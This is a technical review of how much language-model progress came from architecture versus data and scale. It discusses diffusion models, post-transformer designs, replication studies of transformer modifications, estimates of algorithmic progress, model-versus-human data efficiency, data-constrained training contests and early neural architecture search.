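These figures are for a diffusion budget of 10²⁰ FLOP. Smaller blocks improve results partly by making the model more like the ordinary design, since a block of one token is next-token prediction. They also lose some of diffusion's generation speed, which is the main reason to use it. The fitted curve for diffusion over the whole text is slightly steeper than the transformer's, but the two would cross only at about a trillion times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.

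Diffusion models can do better than ordinary transformers when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) trained hundreds of models on limited amounts of text, many of them for repeated passes. Ordinary transformers did better at first but soon stopped improving, and diffusion models overtook them. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that, with limited text, diffusion models that learn to correct randomly replaced tokens did better than those that fill in hidden ones, at sizes of up to 570 million parameters.

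### Designs presented as successors to the transformer

The company Pathway describes its architecture, BDH, as "post-transformer". BDH's layers combine linear attention with other operations in a very wide space of mostly inactive numbers. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) uses the architecture to build a puzzle solver with 150 million parameters. The solver reads a few example pairs of colored grids into a fixed-size memory, then repeatedly updates an internal workspace and writes out only the final grid. It solved 29.5 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles within two attempts, without training on those puzzles' examples.

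Many models score much higher on this test, so Pathway's claim is about cost. The paper calculates a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle from the time used on the chip, and estimates that OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, which scores 34.2 percent, costs about 11 times as much after a price cut. But elsewhere the paper gives $0.00265 per puzzle for the same 29.5 percent score, which would reduce the advantage to about threefold. It also compares Pathway's hardware cost with OpenAI's selling price, and compares a specialist model trained on similar puzzles with a general language model.

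The missing baseline is a transformer with 150 million parameters, trained on the same puzzles with the same compute. Without it, we can't tell whether the low cost comes from the architecture or from the small size and specialized training data. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison, because Pathway keeps the exact update rules and training recipe secret. The score is probably real. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* quotes Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, who says he replicated it. The article also names Richard Zhong as an independent verifier, but he is a co-author of the paper.

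Engdahl and colleagues write that BDH-CQ follows "Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 to 600 billion parameters, but they publish no data to support this. Even if the claim is true, similar exponents would mean that any advantage is about the same constant factor at every scale. A convincing test would be to train BDH and a well-tuned transformer on the same ordinary text at several budgets, then compare their losses and their scores on recall, where fixed-size memories are weak.

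Fujitsu's PHOTON compresses earlier text into summaries at several levels, so that the model rereads less of it for each new token. Fujitsu reports up to 475 times the throughput at 1.2 billion parameters, with some loss of quality. Shrinking a transformer also raises throughput and lowers quality, so this result doesn't yet show that PHOTON is the better design. The right baseline would be a transformer with efficient attention, small enough to match PHOTON's quality. The comparison would also have to include larger models, because a loss of quality that is acceptable at 1.2 billion parameters could take a great deal of compute to make up at larger sizes.

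### How often do improvements carry over?

Most proposed improvements to the transformer have failed when other researchers tried them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 of them in one codebase, using models of about 220 million parameters, and most didn't help. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten architectures at different sizes and found that the best one can change with scale, so a small test can favor the wrong design.

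Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 mostly newer changes. They trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens and compared average accuracy on 12 tests. Across three runs of the unchanged transformer with different random seeds, this average varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Testing 19 changes at the usual 5 percent significance threshold gives a 62 percent chance that at least one useless change looks significant, so they also applied a stricter threshold.

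Only two changes were clearly better by that standard, and five were clearly worse. The best, Softpick, subtracts a small amount from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero. It raised accuracy by 0.9 points. The other, HybridNorm, rescales the vectors at different places in the layer. It raised accuracy by 0.7 points, but at 3 billion parameters its training broke down with all three seeds.

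The results at 3 billion parameters were a little more encouraging. Seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful at the smaller size all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though their ranking changed. But there was only one baseline run at this size, and if it scored low by chance, all seven would look better than they are.

Replacing the softmax with a function that weighs each token independently caused the worst failure, which researchers would have missed if they had measured only loss. The loss rose by only 2.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 16 points. This is a reason for caution about every gain measured only in loss, including those for looped layers and text diffusion.

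Zhao and colleagues used one training recipe for every design, which is fair in one sense but favors designs that suit the recipe. The implementation can matter too, as the results for hyper-connections show. In this test, hyper-connections lowered accuracy by 2 points, and training broke down at 3 billion parameters, while DeepSeek found clear benefits at 27 billion. Zhao and colleagues' codebase couldn't reproduce all of the mixing between streams, which accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Their version also lacked mHC's limits on H, which DeepSeek introduced because the original design was unstable. The improvement Schwethelm and colleagues found in looped models is independent evidence that hyper-connections can help, but it covers only small models. The evidence for mHC and Engram at 27 billion parameters still comes from DeepSeek, which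 developed both.

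## How much past progress came from architecture?

Apart from mixtures of experts, none of the changes in the previous section cut training compute by even half. Yet Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that better methods improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The main explanations proposed in later studies are better data and a single architectural change, the introduction of the transformer in 2017, whose benefit grew with training compute.

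### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of test text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each model's parameters and training tokens count for more the later it came out:

effective N = N × e^(g × years)

Training tokens have a similar formula with their own growth rate. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective tokens every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The actual estimate was 8.4 months.

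The 22,000 is roughly this rate compounded over nine years, and errors in the rate compound too. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time is about 5 to 14 months, which implies a gain of anywhere from 200 to 3 million over nine years. The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gives an even wider range, 2 to 22 months at 90 percent confidence. They also never observed a gain of even 10,000 between any models in their data.

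The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, but some labs have both better methods and larger budgets, so the fit can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, cites a critique by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower because of this problem. At that extreme, nine years of progress would yield about a threefold gain.

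Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer itself contributed a 7.2-fold gain (confidence interval 3.3 to 46), which leaves a factor of about 3,000 for everything else. They found no clear slowdown after 2017, though a modest one might not show up in their data. If their numbers are right, researchers must have found many other improvements.

### Testing one change at a time

To look for these improvements, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one part at a time with an older alternative, and measured the compute-equivalent gain of the newer part.

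| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling vectors before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | The original transformer's position encoding | 1.44 |
| Gated MLP | Ungated MLP | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original transformer's schedule | less than 1.05 |

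Each of these gains is less than a factor of 2, and multiplying the gains in the table overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older choices of rescaling, position encoding, MLP and schedule. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. From an LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

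This is probably because the parts of a design suit one another. An old part may work badly in a modern network but well with the other old parts it came with, so replacing a modern part with an old one hurts performance by more than the modern part contributed to total progress. Multiplying published gains therefore overestimates progress.

The measured totals also depend somewhat on the method. Gundlach and colleagues compared curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead would give 2.7 for the modern transformer over the retro one and 5.9 over the LSTM. Both methods give totals far below 22,000.

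### Why the transformer's gain grows with compute

These tests used very small models, and a gain can change with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design, they fitted the excess loss, meaning the loss above the minimum E:

excess loss = A / Cᵃ

The scaling exponent a was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To find the gain, suppose the old design uses compute C and the new one reaches the same loss with a smaller amount, C_new. Their excess losses are equal:

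A_old / C^(a_old) = A_new / C_new^(a_new)

Solving for C_new shows that it grows in proportion to C^(a_old/a_new). The gain is C divided by C_new, so

gain = constant × C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute as long as the formula holds. For LSTMs and transformers, the power is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so ten times the compute nearly doubles the gain.

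We can check this against the published results. At an excess loss of 3.4, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9. An LSTM would need (3.4/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 98, times as much compute to lower its excess loss to 2.5. The gain should then grow by a factor of 98^0.28, or about 3.6, to 28, which is close to the 29 that Gundlach and colleagues report.

They estimate that the gain was about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. By 2023, a typical notable model used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and they estimate a gain of 352 at that scale, even for transformers with a poor balance of parameters and text. On this account, much of the apparent later progress came from using the same invention at larger scale.

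### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues combine their own results with outside estimates to get a 3,360-fold total gain by 2023. The table shows shares of the logarithm of this total because individual gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of total | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of parameters and text | 352 | 72% | architecture |
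| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% | training recipe |
| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6 | 12% | mostly architecture |

The second row shows the gain from correcting a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula recommends about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and predicts that this change lowers the loss from 2.22 to 2.12. This gain also grows with compute, but it is an upper estimate of what developers gained, since nobody knows how many of them had followed Kaplan's rule.

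The estimate for LSTMs is the weakest part of the calculation. The largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, so the estimate extrapolates the curve over a further factor of 100,000 in compute. Ho criticized an equally long extrapolation in an earlier version of the study. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860.

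Better tuning could also change the result by making LSTMs look much stronger. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each design, but researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, and transformers tend to have a larger advantage on longer texts.

Comparing 3,360 with 22,000 also makes the remaining gap look too small, because the two totals cover different periods. Ho and colleagues' 22,000 covers nine years, but the annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues give for their total implies eleven. With a doubling time of eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000, and the unexplained factor would be 28 instead of 6.5. Both factors are very uncertain given the studies' error margins, but it is too early to say that the two totals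 agree.

Mixtures of experts may fill part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues give them a constant gain of 2, based on earlier studies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites later estimates of 7 at 10²² FLOP from one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP from another. In both, the gain grows with compute. DeepSeek's comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models implied a gain of about 4 to 8. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and make mixtures of experts by far the largest improvement in architecture since the transformer.

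### Progress compared with what?

When an architecture's gain grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older architecture it is compared with. Suppose a developer trains a larger mixture-of-experts model every year and changes nothing except its size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with budgets growing about fourfold a year, these models' gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year. But if their gain over dense transformers is always twofold, the same models show no progress when compared with dense transformers.

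This may explain why Ho and colleagues found no slowdown after 2017. Budgets grew so steadily over time that their fit can't easily separate better methods from larger budgets, although including models of different sizes from the same years makes this possible in principle. As a result, a gain that grows with compute can look like a steady series of inventions.

It also means small developers benefited much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress they account for may amount to only about a 20-fold gain. A forecast based on the historical rate could also be correct when progress is measured against the LSTM, even if today's transformers don't improve at all.

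### Data or models?

Ho and colleagues can't separate better data from better algorithms, because either would let a model reach the same loss with less text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data has mattered more. He compares Llama 2, an open model from 2023, with Qwen3 from 2025, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup but performs much better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which contains far more of the material models are tested on, such as mathematics, code and exam questions.

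Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes", and the comparison has problems. Training on more text also takes more compute, and a model trained on questions like those in a benchmark may have improved less than its score suggests. He also proposed a better experiment, which is to train old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute and see which change helps more.

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran an experiment of this kind and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in September 2026. They chose one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained a model for each of the 49 combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages. Because loss depends on the text, they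 compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the measured gain was 12.0 from better data and 3.7 from better models. The model figure covers both architecture and training recipe, so architecture accounts for only part of it.

These two gains can't be multiplied either. Patel and Han report that changing model and data together improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 would give 44. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. This finding about scores doesn't mean that a developer who already has the best data would gain another factor of 3.7 in efficiency by changing the model.

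Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show many of the benefits of newer designs. They trained every model with a context length of 2,048 tokens, so the experiment doesn't capture improvements that matter for longer texts. It also doesn't include mixtures of experts, because OLMo-2 is a dense model. So 3.7 is probably too low an estimate of architecture's contribution at the scale of today's largest models.

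The figure of 12.0 for data may be too high at that scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit a lot from carefully chosen text. Large models can absorb lower-quality text, and filtering too strictly means training them on the same pages many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite another study, which compared datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP and found that most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, though the researchers claim a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

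Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. They think its main contribution was to make larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or be slowed by communication between chips. A better way of initializing a network may save no compute at small scale, but a run a thousand times larger might fail without it. Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of this, because the old method may never reach the new model's loss, however much compute it uses.

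The studies measured different things, which makes their results for data and for the transformer easier to reconcile. Ho and Gundlach measured loss on ordinary text, while Patel and Han measured test scores. Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that better data helps much less with loss on a fixed text than with test scores. A model trained on schoolbooks may do much better on an exam without being much better at predicting an encyclopedia article. Better data is therefore a good explanation for rising test scores but a poor one for most of Ho and colleagues' factor of 22,000.

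Patel and Han also start later, in 2019, after the switch to transformers, so they couldn't have found the gain from that switch, which dominates Gundlach and colleagues' total. Both teams found that model design has brought only modest savings in small training runs since then.

Byrnes checked this account against nanochat, a recent project that spent $73 to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving could be a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they aren't independent evidence, but they show that a large drop in cost doesn't require a large improvement in architecture.

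### Near an optimum, or between two jumps?

The modest gains since 2017 could mean that the transformer was already close to the best possible design. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, guesses that better learning algorithms have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. He takes this as weak evidence that machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the highest efficiency their data and hardware allow, though he makes an exception for entirely new approaches.

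The scaling exponents also fit this view. The retro transformer's exponent of 0.089 is close to the modern one's 0.093, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant. If the small difference is real, it would roughly double the gain of 1.33 at 2023 budgets, which is still very small compared with the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues instead think progress consists of long periods of small refinements and rare changes of architecture, so large future gains may depend on finding a new architecture. The history of the LSTM supports them. They cite a 2016 study which found that many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit. A researcher could have concluded from it that recurrent networks were close to an optimum, but the transformer appeared a year later. A plateau like this is good evidence that small changes to a design won't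 help much, but it provides little evidence about designs that work differently.

Still, one jump isn't enough to estimate how often jumps happen. Far more people have worked on language models since 2017 than before, with far larger budgets, and nothing they have published has replaced the transformer as the transformer replaced the LSTM. Mixtures of experts might count as a smaller jump if their gain grows with compute. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute may make new improvements worth finding, because some start to help only at that scale. If so, the lack of a successor at past budgets is weaker evidence that future budgets won't produce one.

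The best way to decide between these views would be to measure the scaling exponents of very different designs, each tuned as carefully as the transformer. Measuring a large difference takes little compute. Gundlach and colleagues found the gap in exponents between LSTMs and transformers using models of under 30 million parameters, in three days on eight older GPUs. A new design could be ten times less efficient than the transformer at 10¹⁷ FLOP and still overtake it at about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP if its exponent were better by the same margin. Researchers who tested this design at one small size would reject it, but tests at several small sizes could reveal its better exponent. This also matters for automated research, since programs that test many ideas usually test them at small scale.

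If many such designs had exponents no higher than the transformer's over a wide range of budgets, the case that the transformer is near an optimum would be much stronger. Kimi Linear is one result in that direction, with a slightly lower exponent than full attention, but it is still a close relative of the transformer.

Retesting the LSTM would also help, because several earlier studies found that changing the architecture hardly affects the exponent, and in some theories the exponent depends mainly on the data. If better tuning raised the LSTM's exponent to about 0.09, the transformer's advantage would be closer to a constant factor, and there would be less reason to expect another gain of hundreds of times. If the gap in exponents remained after careful tuning at 10²⁰ FLOP, it would confirm that architecture can change how fast models improve with compute.

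Patel and Han propose repeating their experiment at larger scales. A version that included mixtures of experts and tested architecture separately from the training recipe would show whether the gain of 3.7 grows with compute. If it does, architectures have improved more since 2019 than small experiments suggest, and the plateau results partly from testing at the wrong scale.

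## How much could a better learner save in training data?

People learn to talk, read and reason from far fewer words than any language model needs, so some way of learning from much less text must exist. Dwarkesh Patel argued this in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that the models have made little progress in learning more from each example.

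### The comparison with people

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 210 million words by age 18, close to his figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of the strongest models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

For most of that range, the difference is less than a million-fold, which would require 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on a reported 14.8 trillion tokens, or 74,000 times as many as a person gets.

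One reply is that people learn from sensory data as well as words. Patel estimates that including this data would bring a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, DeepSeek-V3 would have trained on about 150 times as much data as a child, rather than 74,000 times as much. But Patel doubts that sensory data matters much, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others. Byrnes makes the same point in a comment on the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, and adds that a fair count would include the images that models train on. This is a good answer about vision, but it doesn't show that words alone are enough, because a blind child still learns from touch, sound and acting on the world.

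The LessWrong essay argues that the comparison is unfair because evolution and years of experience have prepared people to learn, while a network starts from random numbers. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. He gives its size as 3 GB, but at two bits per letter it is about 0.75 GB, while the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution could still have found a good learning rule and plan for wiring the brain. But AI researchers are looking for a better learning rule too, so evolution's contribution suggests that a better learner is hard to find and doesn't rule one out.

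Experience doesn't fully explain why people need less training data than models, either. Patel notes that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, while a trained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts for each new skill. Byrnes points out that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, games and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

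People and models may also learn different things. In a comment on *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency*, Vladimir Nesov writes that language models are very good at predicting tokens and people are terrible at it. Much of a model's data may therefore go into a skill that people never acquire. Frank (2023) considers a measure closer to what people do, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. Children do this well by middle childhood, while in language models the ability seems to appear only with very large amounts of training data. GPT-3, an early model known for this ability, trained on 500 billion tokens, which is 2,500 times Patel's figure for a person. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, but people need far less data on all of these measures.

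### What would a model of unlimited size save?

Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters for the strongest models. Perhaps models only need to grow. The Chinchilla formula, with its penalties A/Nᵃ for limited size and B/Dᵇ for limited text, shows how much this could help. With the published constants, these penalties are 0.084 and 0.163 for Chinchilla itself. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so its data penalty can rise to 0.247 before its total loss is as high as Chinchilla's. The saving in data is

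(0.247 / 0.163)^(1/0.28) ≈ 4.4

An infinitely large model would therefore still need about 320 billion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion.

The published constants are slightly wrong, however. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. It found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early, and that rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit much worse. The published constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is optimal, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used.

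| Constants | Data exponent | Chinchilla's data penalty | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.28 | 0.163 | 4.4 times |
| Published, unrounded | 0.2849 | 0.142 | 5.2 times |
| Corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3658 | 0.075 | 7.4 times |

Patel gives a figure of about a 10-fold saving for a model with the best balance of parameters and text. The published constants give 8.5 for such a model, so his figure is a little high. Growing a model to the size of the brain would achieve most of the possible saving. With the corrected constants, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 6.6 times less text than Chinchilla. These savings are far smaller than the 2,500-fold or 74,000-fold gap with people.

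This calculation limits only what model size can do for the kind of learner that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, which was a transformer trained with a particular recipe on text it did not repeat many times. A different learner would have its own values of B and b. For example, if it halved B and kept b at its corrected value, it would need 6.7 times less text for the same data penalty. The formula does not limit how far B could fall.

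The calculation also assumes that the penalties for size and data are independent. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that links them and usually predicts new training runs better than one that doesn't. In one set of runs, the linked formula reduced the prediction error by about two thirds for models larger than those used in the fit. The exact factor of 7.4 is therefore uncertain, especially since no experiment can come close to an infinitely large model.

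### Training repeatedly on the same text

According to the LessWrong essay, most ways to close the gap will probably require more compute. Experiments with a fixed amount of text support this. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), Stanford researchers used as much compute as was useful on 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's figure for a person.

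The standard approach is to use a larger model and repeat the text several times. This soon leads to overfitting, where the model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues countered this with stronger regularization, which discourages the network from memorizing. They used weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, and the best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

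They then trained ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Averaging helps because the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and another gives 0.02. Their losses are 0.69 and 3.91, or 2.30 on average, while their average probability of 0.26 has a loss of 1.35.

| Method | Estimated lowest loss | Data saved, estimated limit | Data saved by models they trained |
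|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated passes and larger models | 3.75 | baseline | baseline |
| Adding strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Adding ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The limit in the last row assumes infinitely many models of infinite size, so the 3.75-fold saving from five models of 1.4 billion parameters is better evidence. The baseline already includes repeated passes over the data, so these factors measure only the savings from regularization and ensembles. None of the saving comes from architecture, because every model was an ordinary transformer.

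An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one model, but a single model can be trained to achieve most of the ensemble's improvement. Kim and colleagues had eight models of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model trained alone. They also repeated the main experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the data savings stayed about the same. It is unknown whether the savings would continue up to trillions of tokens.

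The right amount of regularization depends on both model size and the number of passes over the data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that weight decay should be about 2.5 times as strong for a model ten times as large, and 1.6 times as strong when the number of passes doubles. Earlier recipes kept it fixed. On 100 million tokens, one such recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the loss rose with more compute. With better settings and ensembles, the loss was 3.27 at the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much. A new architecture could easily look bad in such a test just because nobody adjusted its weight decay.

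### How much did architecture help in the Slowrun?

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a contest to reach the lowest loss with 100 million tokens of web text. One track limits training to an hour on eight H100 chips, and another has almost no limit. Both started from a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer that already used strong weight decay and repeated passes over the data, and its loss was 3.402. By late April 2026, the record was 3.195 on the one-hour track and 3.001 on the other.

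Because contestants mostly submitted one change at a time, the record lists make it possible to separate architecture from other improvements:

| Type of change | Reduction in loss, one-hour track | Reduction in loss, unlimited track |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 0.098 | 0.079 |
| Ensembles, longer training and learning from earlier models | none | 0.226 |
| Shuffling, weight averaging and other recipe changes | 0.099 | none |
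| Entries that combined several types | 0.010 | 0.096 |
| Total | 0.207 | 0.401 |

The successful architecture changes include gates on attention heads, extra connections from early to late layers, and running some layers several times. They account for about half of the improvement in the one-hour track. In the unlimited track, averaging eight models lowered the loss by 0.138, more than all the separately tested architecture changes combined.

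A reduction of 0.1 is modest. Judging by the losses and savings that Kim and colleagues report, it would cut the text needed by a factor of about 1.3, though they used different text and a different token budget. Some of the smallest steps may also be due to chance. Training time in the one-hour track rose from 47 to 59 minutes, so the architecture changes came with some extra compute.

Q Labs then developed a cheaper way to build ensembles. In *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a training run saves a copy of the model after every two passes. The learning rate then jumps up again so that the next copy turns out differently, and each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before. A separate sample of text determines how much weight each copy gets in the final average. These are the losses for a 1.8-billion-parameter transformer on 100 million tokens:

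| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| One pass | 3.802 |
| Four passes | 3.365 |
| Eight separate models, 32 passes each | 3.048 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 |

The first few repeated passes helped most. Mandal and colleagues estimate that nanochat's ordinary recipe would need 12.9 times as much data to match the final result. That figure can't be compared directly with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because it is measured against a weaker baseline and the network includes some of the contest's architecture changes.

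The saving is still tiny compared with the gap between models and people. The final ensemble trained on about half as many tokens as Patel's figure for a person, went over them hundreds of times, and correctly answered only 49 percent of the questions on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. Byrnes doubts that repeated passes explain how people learn from so little, because a person replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new during that time.

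### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well language models learn from about as many words as a child hears. Its two standard tracks allow up to 10 million or 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). Participants may train on this data for up to ten passes, with no limit on compute within those passes.

A design that wastes compute can still help when training text is scarce. Schwethelm and colleagues found that looping, which means running the same layers repeatedly, made training less compute-efficient. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) ran one block of layers up to 32 times, reusing its parameters so that there were fewer to overfit. Trained on 10 million words, their best looped model averaged 46.16 on three language tests, compared with 45.07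 for the best ordinary transformer. They tried several depths and reported the best, so the true advantage may be slightly smaller.

Changing what the model learns to predict worked even better. The 2025 winner trained on 10 million words learns by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changes during training based on what it already predicts well. It averaged higher than the looped model on a broader set of tests.

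How much some methods help depends on the model. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lets a network learn how to split words into pieces while it trains. The models were trained on 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has heard. The method raised the average score of a model that fills in hidden words from 49.4 to 53.7, but raised a GPT-2-style model's score only from 50.6 to 50.8. Random guessing would score 42.9. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the physical and social world, the best of these models scored 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

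## What did automated search find before research agents, and what did people supply?

People invented nearly all of the designs described so far. Since 2016, researchers have also tried neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program proposes networks, trains them and keeps the best. These programs found several useful changes, a few of which developers still use, but none found a replacement for the transformer. Later experiments showed that much of their success came from choices people made before the search began.

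### The three parts of a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides NAS into a search space, a search method and a way of scoring candidates.

The search space is the set of networks the program may propose. If a network has ten layers and each can use one of four filter sizes, the space contains 4¹⁰, or about a million, networks. Training each for an hour on a single chip would take 120 years, so the program can try only a small share. To keep the space manageable, researchers usually let the program design only a small block, called a cell, and then stack copies of it in an arrangement they chose themselves.

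The search method determines which networks to try. It can pick them at random, make small changes to networks that did well (evolution), or train a second network to propose better ones (reinforcement learning).

Full training gives the most reliable score, but it takes a lot of compute. Many programs therefore train a small version of each candidate, or stop training early if the candidate starts badly. Weight sharing takes even less compute, because all candidates use one common set of parameters and the program can score a new candidate without training it from scratch.

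### Searches for image and language networks

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), from Google, started the modern field of automated architecture search. Its controller, a small recurrent network, outputs the design of an image network one setting at a time, such as the height, width or number of filters in a layer. The program then trains that network and tests it on images that were not used in training. If the score is above the recent average, the controller becomes more likely to repeat those settings.

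Zoph and Le's program trained 12,800 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) gives the search time as three to four weeks, which is about 20,000 days of GPU time. The best design had an error rate of 4.47 percent. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error rate to 3.65 percent, still above the 3.46 percent of the best network designed by people.

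They also searched for a recurrent cell to replace the LSTM on Penn Treebank, a small text dataset. The new cell reached a perplexity of 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the previous best model, but used more than twice as many parameters. With 25 million parameters, it reached 64.0. Li and Talwalkar's later comparison includes an ordinary LSTM of about that size that reached 57.3 thanks to stronger regularization, so better training had lowered perplexity more than the search for a new cell.

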